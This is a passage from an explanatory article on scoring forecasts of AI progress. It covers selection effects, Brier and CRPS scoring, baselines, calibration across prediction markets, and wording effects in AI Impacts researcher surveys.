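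Lehmann's remedy is to drop every question whose deadline falls after the scoring date, including those that have already resolved. This throws away data, so he thinks it is better to collect a probability for each year from the start. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in California over 30 years, and nobody can properly score those forecasts until 2038. If it had published yearly probabilities, anyone could score the forecasts for the years that have passed.

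Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of ten milestones a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Each has a 5% chance of arriving in each year from 2021 to 2030, and so a 30% chance by the end of 2026. By then three of the ten have arrived, as expected.

| What the scorer counts at the end of 2026 | Forecast | Share that arrived | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the three arrivals, against the forecast for 2030 | 50% | 100% | Far too cautious |
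| All ten, against the forecast for 2030 | 50% | 30% | Too optimistic |
| All ten, against the forecast for 2026 | 30% | 30% | Correct |

The dates are even more misleading than the probabilities. The forecaster gave every milestone an even chance of arriving by the end of 2030. The milestones that arrived before the end of 2026 would have done so around the end of 2023 on average, so a perfect forecaster judged only on those milestones appears to predict arrivals seven years too late.

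Scoring only the milestones that have arrived can also favor a worse forecaster. A rival who gave every milestone a 90% chance by 2030 has a Brier score of 0.01 on the three arrivals, against 0.25 for the perfect forecaster, where lower is better. Scoring all ten milestones at the end of 2026, with the rival's 90% spread evenly over the decade, gives the rival 0.27 and the perfect forecaster 0.21.

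Choosing the correct row of the table requires knowing the forecaster's probability for 2026, here 30%. Someone who says only "50% by 2030" hasn't given one, so the scorer has to assume it. If the forecaster expected most of the progress late in the decade and would have said 15% for 2026, three arrivals out of ten would be twice as many as expected. The number of arrivals also depends on luck. With ten independent milestones at 30% each, five or more will arrive about 15% of the time. That chance is higher if a single advance can bring several at once.

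### Which underestimates survive

Questions with fixed dates avoid this selection effect, because their outcomes become known on the same day whether the result is high or low. The evidence from them therefore still holds, including the underestimates of MATH, MMLU and QuALITY scores in the 2022 tournament and of Cybench scores and AI company revenue in the AI Digest survey. Other fixed-date forecasts were too high. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo.

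The tournament's Olympiad question is less secure because it asked for the year AI would win. If AI had not won by 2025, the question would not be among the 38 with known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute says the tournament's question about the date of the first publicly known advanced AI can't be resolved until 2030. Without the Olympiad question, the average probability that superforecasters gave to the AI outcomes rises from 9.7% to 12.2%, and the experts' average rises from 24.6% to 30.0%. (These are averages of the institute's published figures.) Both groups still underestimated AI progress, but by slightly less.

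Selection weakens the evidence from milestone dates much more. The December 2024 survey's median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem was about 28 years later than the apparent solution in 2026. That gap doesn't measure the error, because a respondent whose median is 2054 can still see some chance of success by 2026. A fair test would need the probability respondents gave to a solution by the end of 2026 and the number of other milestones in the survey reached by then. The forecasts could still do badly on that test. If respondents gave each milestone a 1% chance by 2026, even one success among a few dozen would be a surprise.

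Levermore (2023) did this kind of test on a 2016 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The survey asked machine learning researchers when each of 32 narrow tasks, such as writing simple Python code or folding laundry, would be feasible. Levermore scored all 32 in February 2023 and judged that 10 had become feasible, while the researchers had expected about 9 by then.

Scoring only the ten tasks that had arrived would have made the experts' forecasts look too late. Levermore's table shows that for six of them, the median expert's even-chance date was 2026, ten years after the survey, so they arrived more than three years early. But experts had also given eight tasks at least an even chance of arriving by the date he scored, and four of those, including folding laundry and winning at StarCraft, hadn't arrived. Overall, the experts were about right.

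This result depends on some difficult judgements. The survey counted a task as feasible when a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore could check only what labs had publicly done, so he probably undercounted the tasks that had become feasible. His 90% interval for that number is 7 to 15. His Brier score for the experts is 0.21, while the version at AI Impacts, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gives 0.19. He also scored the forecasts before most of the recent progress. The experts' forecasts gave 15 of the 32 tasks an even chance of becoming feasible by 2026, so scoring them again now would be a much better test.

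Short-term forecasts scored before their deadline, like several on Todd's scorecard, have the same problem. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions for the end of 2026 as they stood on 13 August, five with a probability of about 80% and five with about 20%. The fair test of those probabilities is whether about five of the ten come true by the end of the year, not how many had by August.

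Unscheduled events cause a second error in the opposite direction. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, removed questions with later deadlines from the Metaculus data and found that people still overestimated events that could happen early. Of the unscheduled events that forecasters gave a 25% chance, 17.1% happened, compared with 23.2% for events with a fixed date, such as elections. The difference persisted after Hoga and Lehmann adjusted for topic and compared each of 202 forecasters' predictions for the two kinds of events.

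Their explanation is impatience. Metaculus awards points as soon as an outcome is known, so a forecaster who values early points more has a reason to overstate the probability of an event that could happen early. Suppose the event has probability p, including a probability q of happening early, and the forecaster values an early reward 1 + r times as much as a late one. Under the Brier score, the best forecast to report is (p + qr) / (1 + qr). With p = 50%, q = 20% and r = 0.5, that is 54.5%.

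Some platforms have also given a more direct incentive to forecast high probabilities at the start of a question. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a scoring rule that gave full participation credit to people who forecast for only the first ten days of a 100-day question if the question resolved on day ten.

Hoga and Lehmann can't rule out that people simply overestimate unscheduled events, but they point out that forecasts tend to be too low when a question asks whether the event will *not* happen, which fits their explanation better. Only about 3% of the forecasts on unscheduled events were about AI, so the result doesn't show that people overestimate AI milestones on Metaculus, but it does mean that leaving early arrivals in the data can hide a real overestimate. Hoga and Lehmann recommend asking whether an event will have happened by a fixed date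 and rewarding people only on that date.

### Memorable predictions and vague ones

People also select predictions when they decide which ones to remember. A simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compared a perfect forecaster with an "extremist" whose forecasts were always 2.5 units too high. Over 10,000 cases, the extremist's average error was 2.51 and the perfect forecaster's was 0.64. But on the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.16 against 1.35. Similarly, if people judge AI forecasters only after a breakthrough, those who always predict breakthroughs will seem the wisest. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by the number given, not by the outcome, and then checking how often the events in each group happened.

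Lists of failed predictions have the opposite bias. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) collects 29 claims made between 1950 and 2025, one per person, and includes only claims that proved wrong. Such a list can show what kinds of mistake people make, but neither it nor a list of successes can show how often they make them. Calculating a success rate requires a full record like the one published by the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that marks each of its predictions as a hit, a partial hit or a miss.

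People remember the bold claims about AI from the 1950s and 1960s but forget more cautious early forecasts. In the earliest expert survey on when human-level computing would arrive, conducted in 1973, almost all participants thought it was more than twenty years away. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, cites this result in a review of the forecasting literature. Judging the period by its best-known quotations would make experts seem much more optimistic than they were.

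Vague predictions mostly go unscored. For 2017, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage predicted "something really impressive" in transfer learning, which means using what a system learned on one task to do another. When he scored his forecasts, he had to ask specialists for help, and he found that he had also left out details of how to judge his numerical forecasts about Atari games. Most people don't try to score such forecasts, so the predictions that get scored are mainly about things that are easy to measure, such as benchmark results. If AI improves faster on benchmarks than in everyday work, as many researchers suspect, the scored predictions will overstate how much people underestimated AI in general.

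### Checklist for scoring a forecasting round

- Before looking at the results, write down which benchmark version counts, how many attempts a system may have, what it may cost, and whose tests decide the outcome.
- Check that the starting value follows the same rules as the outcome.
- Note which leading systems nobody tested, and treat a best score as a minimum if there are any.
- Calculate the score with and without disputed or voided questions.
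- Choose one scoring date and drop every question with a later deadline, even if it has already resolved.
- For milestones, count all of those in the original list, including the ones still pending, and compare the number that arrived with the probabilities forecast for the scoring date.
- Use complete lists of predictions from before the outcomes were known, and report how many were too vague to score.

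## Scoring the forecasts and splitting the score

The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score. For N forecasts it is

B = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

where fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. The rule rewards honesty, because someone who believes an event has a 30% chance gets the best expected score by saying 30%.

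The total Brier score doesn't show what kind of mistake a forecaster made. Murphy's 1973 decomposition partly does, by grouping forecasts that gave the same probability. Let nₖ be the number of forecasts in group k, fₖ the probability they gave, ōₖ the share of their events that happened, and ō the share of all N events that happened. The Brier score then equals miscalibration, (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)², minus discrimination, (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)², plus base uncertainty, ō(1 − ō).

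| Part | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)² | How far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happened (lower is better) |
| Discrimination | (1/N) Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)² | How well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones (higher is better) |
| Base uncertainty | ō(1 − ō) | The score of someone who gave every event the probability ō, which depends only on the questions |

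Suppose a panel makes 20 forecasts. It gives ten events a probability of 0.2, and five of them happen. It gives ten others 0.6, and nine happen. In all, 14 of the 20 events happen, so ō is 0.7. Both groups of forecasts are 0.3 too low, so miscalibration is 0.3² = 0.09. The shares that happened, 0.5 and 0.9, are each 0.2 from the overall share, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. Base uncertainty is 0.7 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.21. The Brier score is 0.09 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.26.

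That total is slightly worse than answering 50% every time, even though the events the panel thought more likely did happen much more often. Adding 0.3 to every forecast removes the miscalibration and lowers the score to 0.17, which is better than the 0.21 that someone would get from knowing the overall share in advance. The panel had real skill, but its forecasts were consistently too low. Because this correction was chosen after seeing the outcomes, it tells us something about the panel only if it also improves forecasts that weren't used to choose it.

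Miscalibration squares the gaps, so it doesn't show their direction. For example, a second panel might give ten events 0.1, of which four happen, and ten events 0.9, of which six happen. Its miscalibration is also 0.09, but its average forecast of 0.5 matches the share of events that happened. This panel is overconfident, and adding a constant to its forecasts would make them worse. A scorer should therefore report the Brier score along with the average forecast minus the share of events that happened. This difference is −0.3 for the first panel and 0 for the second.

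Adding a constant also fails for high probabilities, since a forecast of 0.8 would become 1.1. A common alternative works with the log-odds of a probability p, written logit(p) and equal to ln(p/(1 − p)). Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fits the equation

logit(P) = a + b × logit(p)

where p is the forecast and P is the corrected probability. If a is positive, the forecasts are generally too low. If b is above 1, they are too close to 50%, and if it is below 1 they are too extreme. For the first panel, a is 1.70 and b is 1.23, so the corrected version of a 50% forecast would be about 85%.

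Levermore ran a similar check on the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, whose forecasts had scored 0.21. Moving all the forecast dates later by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26, and moving them earlier by the same factor worsened it to 0.29. As of early 2023, the researchers' dates needed no large shift in either direction.

The Brier score distinguishes poorly between small probabilities. One question in the 2022 tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and the domain experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If it doesn't happen, the two forecasts get nearly the same score, 0.0001 and 0.0081. If it does, they score 0.98 and 0.83, although the experts thought it nine times as likely. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of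 the probability given to what happened, would in that case be 4.6 for the superforecasters and 2.4 for the experts. It penalizes confident mistakes more, so a single very bad forecast can dominate the average.

### Levels and dates

Many AI forecasts are distributions over a score or a date. The easiest check is where the outcome fell in the distribution. If a forecaster gave an 80% chance that the best score would be at most 50, and it was 50, the outcome fell at the 80th percentile. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the outcomes of many questions spread evenly over the percentiles, with about 10% of them in each 10-point range.

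| Where the outcomes fall | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Mostly at high percentiles | The centre was too low |
| Mostly at low percentiles | The centre was too high |
| At both ends, with few in the middle | The ranges were too narrow |
| Mostly in the middle | The ranges were too wide |

For dates the meaning is reversed, since a low percentile means that the event came sooner than expected.

In the 2022 tournament, both groups' forecasts for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY were centred too low, since the scores that AI reached apparently all fell in the upper half of each group's distributions.

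Forecasts for 16 AI questions on Metaculus seem to have had ranges that were too narrow. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* reports that only two outcomes fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles, where about eight should have. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly about once in 500 tries. The analysis attributes the misses to overconfidence. Wider ranges would have included more of the outcomes, whereas shifting every forecast towards faster or slower progress would have helped only if most of the 14 misses were on the same side.

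The two questions whose outcomes fell inside the range were both about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic in a given year, and such counts tend to follow their trend. One of the harder questions was about how many machines would pass a certain speed on a supercomputing benchmark. Forecasters had to predict both how many machines would be fast enough and whether their owners would keep submitting results.

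The 2016 survey looks better on both measures. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that the experts predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and that only one, beating people at Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range. A well-calibrated 90% range should miss about one milestone in 12. The tally depends on what had happened by the time Asterisk made it, though, and some more distant milestones had no outcome yet.

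*You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) is a questionnaire that lets people test their own ranges. It asks about 30 questions, half of which call for a range that the respondent is 90% sure will contain the answer. Respondents can ask for a yearly reminder of their forecasts, from January 2026 to January 2030. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, argues that people with firm opinions about AI would have been just as confident five years earlier, and wrong. Respondents can check themselves for this overconfidence by counting the answers that fall outside their ranges. Someone with 15 accurate 90% ranges would miss one or two answers on average and would miss five or more only about 1% of the time, again assuming that the questions are independent.

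In the AI Digest survey, 87% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the SWE-bench Verified result, but all of those ranges were checked against the same result. If the score had been ten points higher, most of them might have missed. The survey tested its respondents' ranges on only five outcomes in total, however many people answered.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, combines the centre and the width in one number. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most x, and H(x) is 0 below the actual outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards, then

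CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every yes/no question of the form "will the outcome be at most x?" Lower scores are better. If a forecast names a single value with certainty, its score is the distance between that value and the outcome.

Suppose that a benchmark score turns out to be 60%, and that four forecasters gave bell-shaped distributions.

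| Forecast centre | Standard deviation | CRPS (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 14.5 |
| 40% | 20 | 12.0 |
| 60% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 60% | 20 | 4.7 |

Doubling the width improves the scores of forecasters whose centre was wrong, though much less than moving the centre would, and worsens the scores of those whose centre was right. We can't tell from one question whether the centre or the width needed correcting, because an outcome at the 98th percentile is equally consistent with a centre that was too low and a range that was too narrow. Even if the centres were right, three outcomes in a row would fall on the same side a quarter of the time.

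Forecasts of dates need one adjustment, because an event that hasn't happened yet has no date to compare with the forecast. The remedy, which Lehmann suggested, is to use yearly probabilities and score only the years that have passed. Suppose a forecaster gave an event a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2024, 25% by the end of 2025 and 45% by the end of 2026. If it happened in 2025, the three Brier scores are 0.01, 0.56 and 0.30, and the average is 0.29. If it still hasn't happened by the end of 2026, the average is 0.09. The three yearly scores describe one event, so they aren't three separate pieces of evidence.

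### Simple baselines

Whether a score is good depends on what a simple method would have scored on the same questions. A common way to make this comparison is the skill score, 1 − S/R, where S is the forecaster's score and R is the simple method's. Zero means the forecaster did no better than the simple method, and a negative number means the forecaster did worse.

For quantities that change over time, the two standard baselines are no change and a continuation of the recent trend. On the AI Digest survey's four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average, while assuming no change from the starting values would have missed by 30. That is a skill score of about 67%, though no change was an easy baseline to beat on AI benchmarks in 2025. Both averages are calculated from numbers Epoch AI published, using the later starting value where there were two.

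Trend extrapolation is a better test, but someone has to choose the trend. The best FrontierMath score rose from 24% to about 41% in 2025, so a straight line pointed to about 58% at the end of 2026. A line through o3's jump from 2% to about 25% would have passed 100% long before the end of 2025. The scorer has to choose the line before the outcome is known, or they can pick one that makes a forecaster look good or bad.

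The 58% baseline would also have been far too low, since Todd reports 94% by September 2026. A forecaster who said 58% at the start of the year would have used the recent record as well as the simple method did and still missed by 36 points, because progress sped up. People often confuse this kind of error with poor use of the recent record, and comparing forecasts with a baseline separates the two.

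Individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either method, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The institute could show whether the same holds for AI by publishing the comparison for the AI questions alone. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) report in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* that markets on disease outbreaks, where traders are self-selected and typically lack training in epidemiology, also do worse than simple methods.

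The choice of baseline for yes/no questions led to a dispute about Metaculus. In reply to a claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance", Metaculus analysed 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people. The community's combined forecast scored 0.207. The "near chance" claim was based on a score of 0.237 from a small subset of the questions.

Metaculus compared its score with the scores from always answering 50%, which gives 0.25, and from answering with random probabilities, which gives 0.33 on average. A third baseline is the base uncertainty in Murphy's formula, which depends on the share of events that happened. If 30% of them did, it would be 0.21.

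| Baseline | Its Brier score | Skill at 0.207 (all 64 questions) | Skill at 0.237 (the subset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random probabilities | 0.33 | 38% | 29% |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 17% | 5% |
| Always 30%, if 30% of events happened | 0.21 | 1% | −13% |

The same forecasts look strong in one part of the table and worthless in another. The last row is hypothetical and a little unfair, since nobody knew in advance what share of the questions would resolve yes. A fair version would use the share of earlier AI questions that resolved yes. Still, always answering 50% is a very weak baseline on a platform where most proposed events don't happen, so beating it by 17% is only modest evidence of skill.

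Levermore judged 10 of the 32 tasks in the 2016 researcher survey feasible, which makes the base uncertainty 0.215. The experts' score of 0.21 is well below 0.25 but almost identical to the base uncertainty, while the AI Impacts score of 0.19 is about 12% better than the base uncertainty. The experts were right about how many tasks would become feasible, but less clearly right about which ones.

Metaculus also pointed out that a high Brier score can come from hard questions. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of p(1 − p) on an event with true probability p, which is more than 0.207 whenever p is between about 30% and 70%. In a simulation that treated the community's forecasts as perfectly calibrated, the score on these 64 questions was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. So the data are compatible with perfect calibration, and 64 questions are too few to show much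 more. Metaculus staff did the analysis and had an interest in the answer, as a commenter noted when asking for the data.

On 88 questions about quantities, the community scored a CRPS of 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the allowed range. Metaculus concluded that its forecasters do better on quantities than on events. But the even spread is again a weak baseline. It scores about 0.167 on average when outcomes are equally likely anywhere in the range, so 0.172 is about what we would expect from a method with no knowledge. Metaculus also rescales every range to run from 0 to 1, so setting a very wide range makes all the errors look small.

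A platform's score also depends on how it weights forecasts over time and which questions it includes. Metaculus averages over the life of each question. If the community forecast was 30% for 90 days and 90% for the last ten, and the event happened, the time-weighted score is 0.44, while the final forecast alone scores 0.01. Its "AI-related" questions covered laws, export bans, company strategy and funding as well as what AI systems can do, so a good record on them is not necessarily a good record on capabilities, as Metaculus acknowledged.

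### Bias, information and noise

Murphy's formula describes the forecasts but doesn't explain why the forecasters gave them. A 2021 model by Ville Satopää and colleagues goes further by splitting accuracy into bias, information and noise. In the model, everything relevant to a question adds up to a single number, drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the event happens if this number is above zero. A forecaster sees an imperfect version of the number and converts it into a probability as if it were reliable.

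Bias is the average amount by which the forecaster's version is too high or too low. Information is how closely that version moves with the true number, from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything. Noise is variation unrelated to the event, which might come from a misread question or the forecaster's mood.

Estimating bias, information and noise requires many people's forecasts on the same questions, along with the outcomes. The share of events that happened determines the centre of the bell curve, and comparing the average forecast with that share gives the bias. Information shows up as higher forecasts for the events that went on to happen, while variation that doesn't track the outcomes is noise. A Bayesian procedure estimates everything together and gives a range for each part. Estimates for two groups then show how much of the difference in their Brier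 scores comes from each part.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the four-year tournament for the US intelligence community that produced the first superforecasters. Training, teamwork and selecting the best people had each improved accuracy there, and less noise was consistently a large part of the improvement. Superforecasters apparently owe much of their advantage to steadier judgement, not only to knowing more.

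The table shows the size of these effects as Brier scores, calculated from the model for an invented panel. Half of the events happen, and everyone has the same information, set at 0.5. The noise has a variance of 0.5 and is independent between people. The bias is −0.5, which lowers the average forecast from 50% to 31% when there is no noise.

| Panel | One member's score | Score of the median of a very large panel |
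|---|---|---|
| No bias or noise | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Noise only | 0.232 | 0.167 |
| Bias only | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Bias and noise | 0.255 | 0.210 |

Taking the median removes all the noise, because people's random errors cancel, but it leaves the shared bias unchanged. In the last row, each member scores slightly worse than someone who always answers 50%, while the median scores respectably but is still too low. Something similar may have happened in the 2022 tournament, where taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but the AI forecasts were still too low.

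Disagreement between LEAP's experts made up 51% of the variation in their forecasts. That figure is calculated from the forecasts alone, without outcomes, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement is noise that a median could remove. Experts can also disagree because they have different biases or because some know more than others. In the last case, taking the median throws away what the better-informed experts knew.

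The LEAP split helps set the width of a group's range. Experts' own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variation, so if a typical expert's uncertainty about a score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the panel's combined distribution has a standard deviation of about 14. A scorer who uses only the spread of the experts' medians or only the width of their individual ranges will get a range about 30% too narrow and may blame the panel for being overconfident.

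Medians can also be too close to 50%. If an event starts at 50% and two people each have separate evidence that raises their forecast to 70%, someone with both pieces of evidence should say about 84%, but the median is 70%. For this reason some platforms push the combined forecast away from 50%, which forecasters call extremising. Metaculus has a second forecast that does this and also gives more weight to people with better records. On the 64 AI events it scored 0.182, better than the community's 0.207. On the 88 quantities it did slightly worse, at 0.103 against 0.096. According to Metaculus staff, the community was already overconfident on the quantities it got most wrong, and extremising made that worse.

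No one seems to have fitted the model to several rounds of forecasts about AI capabilities. Fitting it would take many resolved questions that two groups both answered. The 38 questions from the 2022 tournament, only a few of them about AI, would give very uncertain estimates.

### Calibration by subject area

The 2026 preprint *The knowability of the future* measured calibration on about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, far more than any AI survey could provide. The questions cover 12 subject areas, with horizons from hours to years. Events that the platforms gave a p% chance happened about p% of the time. The journal PNAS published the paper in October. The published abstract, as quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), adds that finer analysis found systematic over- and underestimates in some highly consequential areas.

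According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the platforms overestimated the probability of events related to military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of those related to elections. Calibration was already good a quarter of the way through the period a question was open. Accuracy improved after that mainly because forecasters got better at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't (discrimination).

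The finding that the platforms overestimated technology seems to contradict the AI benchmark forecasts, which were mostly too low, but the two probably involve different kinds of question. Technology questions on markets are often about whether a company will release something by a certain date, and delays are common. Benchmark questions are about how high a score will go. Lowering all technology forecasts because of the PNAS result would have made the 2022 tournament's AI forecasts even worse. Any early arrivals left in the data would also hide part of the platforms' overestimate.

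Le's study applied the equation with a and b from earlier in this section to 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts up to the end of 2025. Prices on political events were persistently too close to 50%. A political contract priced at 70 cents a week before the outcome, which people would read as a 70% chance, corresponded to a chance of about 83%. Prices for weather in the next day or two were too extreme. At a price of 75 cents, political events happened about 89% of the time and weather events about 69%.

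Neither result carries over directly to AI. Kalshi's six subject areas in the study don't include technology, and on Polymarket, technology launches fall in a leftover category that makes up 42.5% of the markets. Prices more than a month before the outcome were too close to 50%, with b averaging 1.32, but correcting for this by moving forecasts away from 50% would have made the AI misses described here worse. With b at 1.32 and a at 0, a forecast of 10% becomes 5%, and these misses were events that forecasters thought unlikely but that happened. Those forecasts needed a larger a instead.

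Le also found that, under conservative assumptions, roughly half of the raw variation in b between subjects, horizons and trade sizes was estimation noise. This noise can be large even with hundreds of millions of trades, because thousands of trades on one election all depend on a single result.

### Small samples and the choice of groups

Records of AI forecasts are tiny by comparison, and Murphy's formula gives unreliable results when there are few questions. In the invented panel at the start of this section, a true rate of 20% would produce five or more successes out of ten about 3% of the time, and a true rate of 60% would produce nine or more about 5% of the time. Both results together would be very unlikely if the events were independent, but a cautious reader who had only one of the two groups would want more data.

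Luck also tends to inflate both miscalibration and discrimination. In a small group of forecasts, the share of events that happened almost never exactly equals the true probability, and squaring the gap counts every deviation as miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who answers 64 questions, spread over ten groups from 5% to 95%, has an expected miscalibration of 0.026 instead of 0. If half of the events happen, a forecaster with no ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones would show a discrimination of about 0.035 on 64 questions in ten groups. That is nearly as large as the 0.04 in the invented example, where the forecaster had real skill.

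The worst case is one group per forecast. Every group's share is then either 0 or 1, so the formula still adds up, but discrimination is perfect (equal to base uncertainty) and miscalibration equals the whole Brier score, whatever the forecasts were.

Most scorers avoid this by putting similar forecasts in one bin, such as everything from 50% to 60%. This makes the groups larger, but the three parts no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, since forecasts within a bin differ. Moving a boundary can also change the result. For example, a boundary at 60% separates forecasts of 59% and 61%, but one at 65% doesn't. Scorers should fix the bins before seeing the outcomes and report whether another reasonable choice changes the conclusion. With fewer than about 100 questions, the data can probably support at most two or three bins. Scorers can instead fit only a and b, which requires no bins.

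Dividing the questions by subject makes the groups smaller again. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Its analysis broke the results down by category, crowd size and time horizon. Dividing 69 questions evenly among five categories would leave about 14 in each, and the share of events that happened in a group of 14 can easily be 13 points away from the true probability by chance.

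Questions that share a cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of r, N questions provide about as much evidence as N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions provide about as much as two. The value of r for AI benchmarks is unknown, but benchmark scores often rise together when a new model comes out. To get a range for a forecast score that accounts for this, a scorer can group the questions by the advance that decided them and resample whole groups instead of single questions. For most AI forecasting rounds so far, that would leave a handful of groups and a very wide range.

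## Measuring errors caused by how the question was asked

Organisers can measure framing errors as soon as the answers come in, whereas most forecast errors show up only after a question has resolved. They randomly split the respondents into two halves and give each half a different wording of the same question. If the two halves' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must have caused the difference.

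Such an experiment can also put a minimum on the error. Suppose two wordings describe the same event, and the median date from the half of the respondents who saw one wording is 20 years later than the median from the other half. Whatever the right date is, the two medians' errors add up to at least 20 years, so at least one median must be off by ten years or more, though the experiment doesn't show which.

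AI Impacts has built experiments of this kind into its surveys of AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on the largest survey, run in October 2023, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The organisers randomly chose which version of a question each respondent got. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the group has kept all the wordings in later rounds because answers in earlier rounds were sensitive to wording. The group also tested drafts by having people explain aloud what they thought the questions meant, so careless drafting is an unlikely explanation for the differences between answers to different wordings.

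### All tasks or all occupations

In the 2023 survey, 1,714 respondents forecast when what AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence would arrive, the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group of 774 forecast the full automation of labour, defined as the point at which unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey told both groups to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as with serving on a jury.

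The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

The two dates are also in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and the full automation of labour should come no later than the automation of all tasks. Respondents put it 69 years later, and the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

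Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they list some differences between the two sets of questions. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, people had to give dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name a job likely to be among the last to go. In the paper's 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues add that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or may have forecast adoption despite the instructions, which would be a scope error.

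The assumption about disruption probably explains only part of the gap. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the original analysis and found that the occupation forecast reaches only 20% in 2051, when the task forecast has passed 50%. For the assumption to explain the whole gap, researchers would have to think a major disruption to science by 2051 was at least 60% likely, which few probably do. (With a 40% chance of no disruption, a 50% chance of machines that can do every task falls to 20%.)

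The idea about physical work also fits poorly with the jobs respondents named as the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. AI researchers may have thought of jobs like their own. Thinking about particular hard jobs first remains a plausible cause, but the survey can't test it, because everyone who answered the occupation question had thought about such jobs first.

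### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also asked every question about dates in two formats, and each respondent saw only one of them. Half got the fixed-probabilities format and said how many years it would take for an event to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half got the fixed-years format and gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. For the question about all tasks, the last horizon was 40 years instead of 50, because the organisers kept a mistake from an earlier survey for consistency.

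Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and their answers implied a 50% chance of machines that can do every task within 17 years. The other half were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, combines the two. The fixed-years question also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

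The difference doesn't come from the way AI Impacts processed the answers, since it also appears in the raw medians that Adamczewski published.

| Median answer in 2023 | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
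| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

People asked to name a date gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 20 years. People asked for the probability at 20 years said 30%, and reached 50% only at 40 years. Each group had roughly 850 people, so sampling error is a point or two and can't explain the 20-point gap.

For occupations, the two formats roughly agree on when the chance reaches 10%: one gives 40 years and the other 50. They can't be compared at 50%, because the median respondent in the fixed-years half still gave a 10% chance at the furthest horizon. The gap between tasks and occupations is large in both formats.

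Narrower questions show the same pattern. For retail salespeople, the median respondent in the fixed-years half gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities half, about 85% of respondents gave a date before 2043 for a 50% chance.

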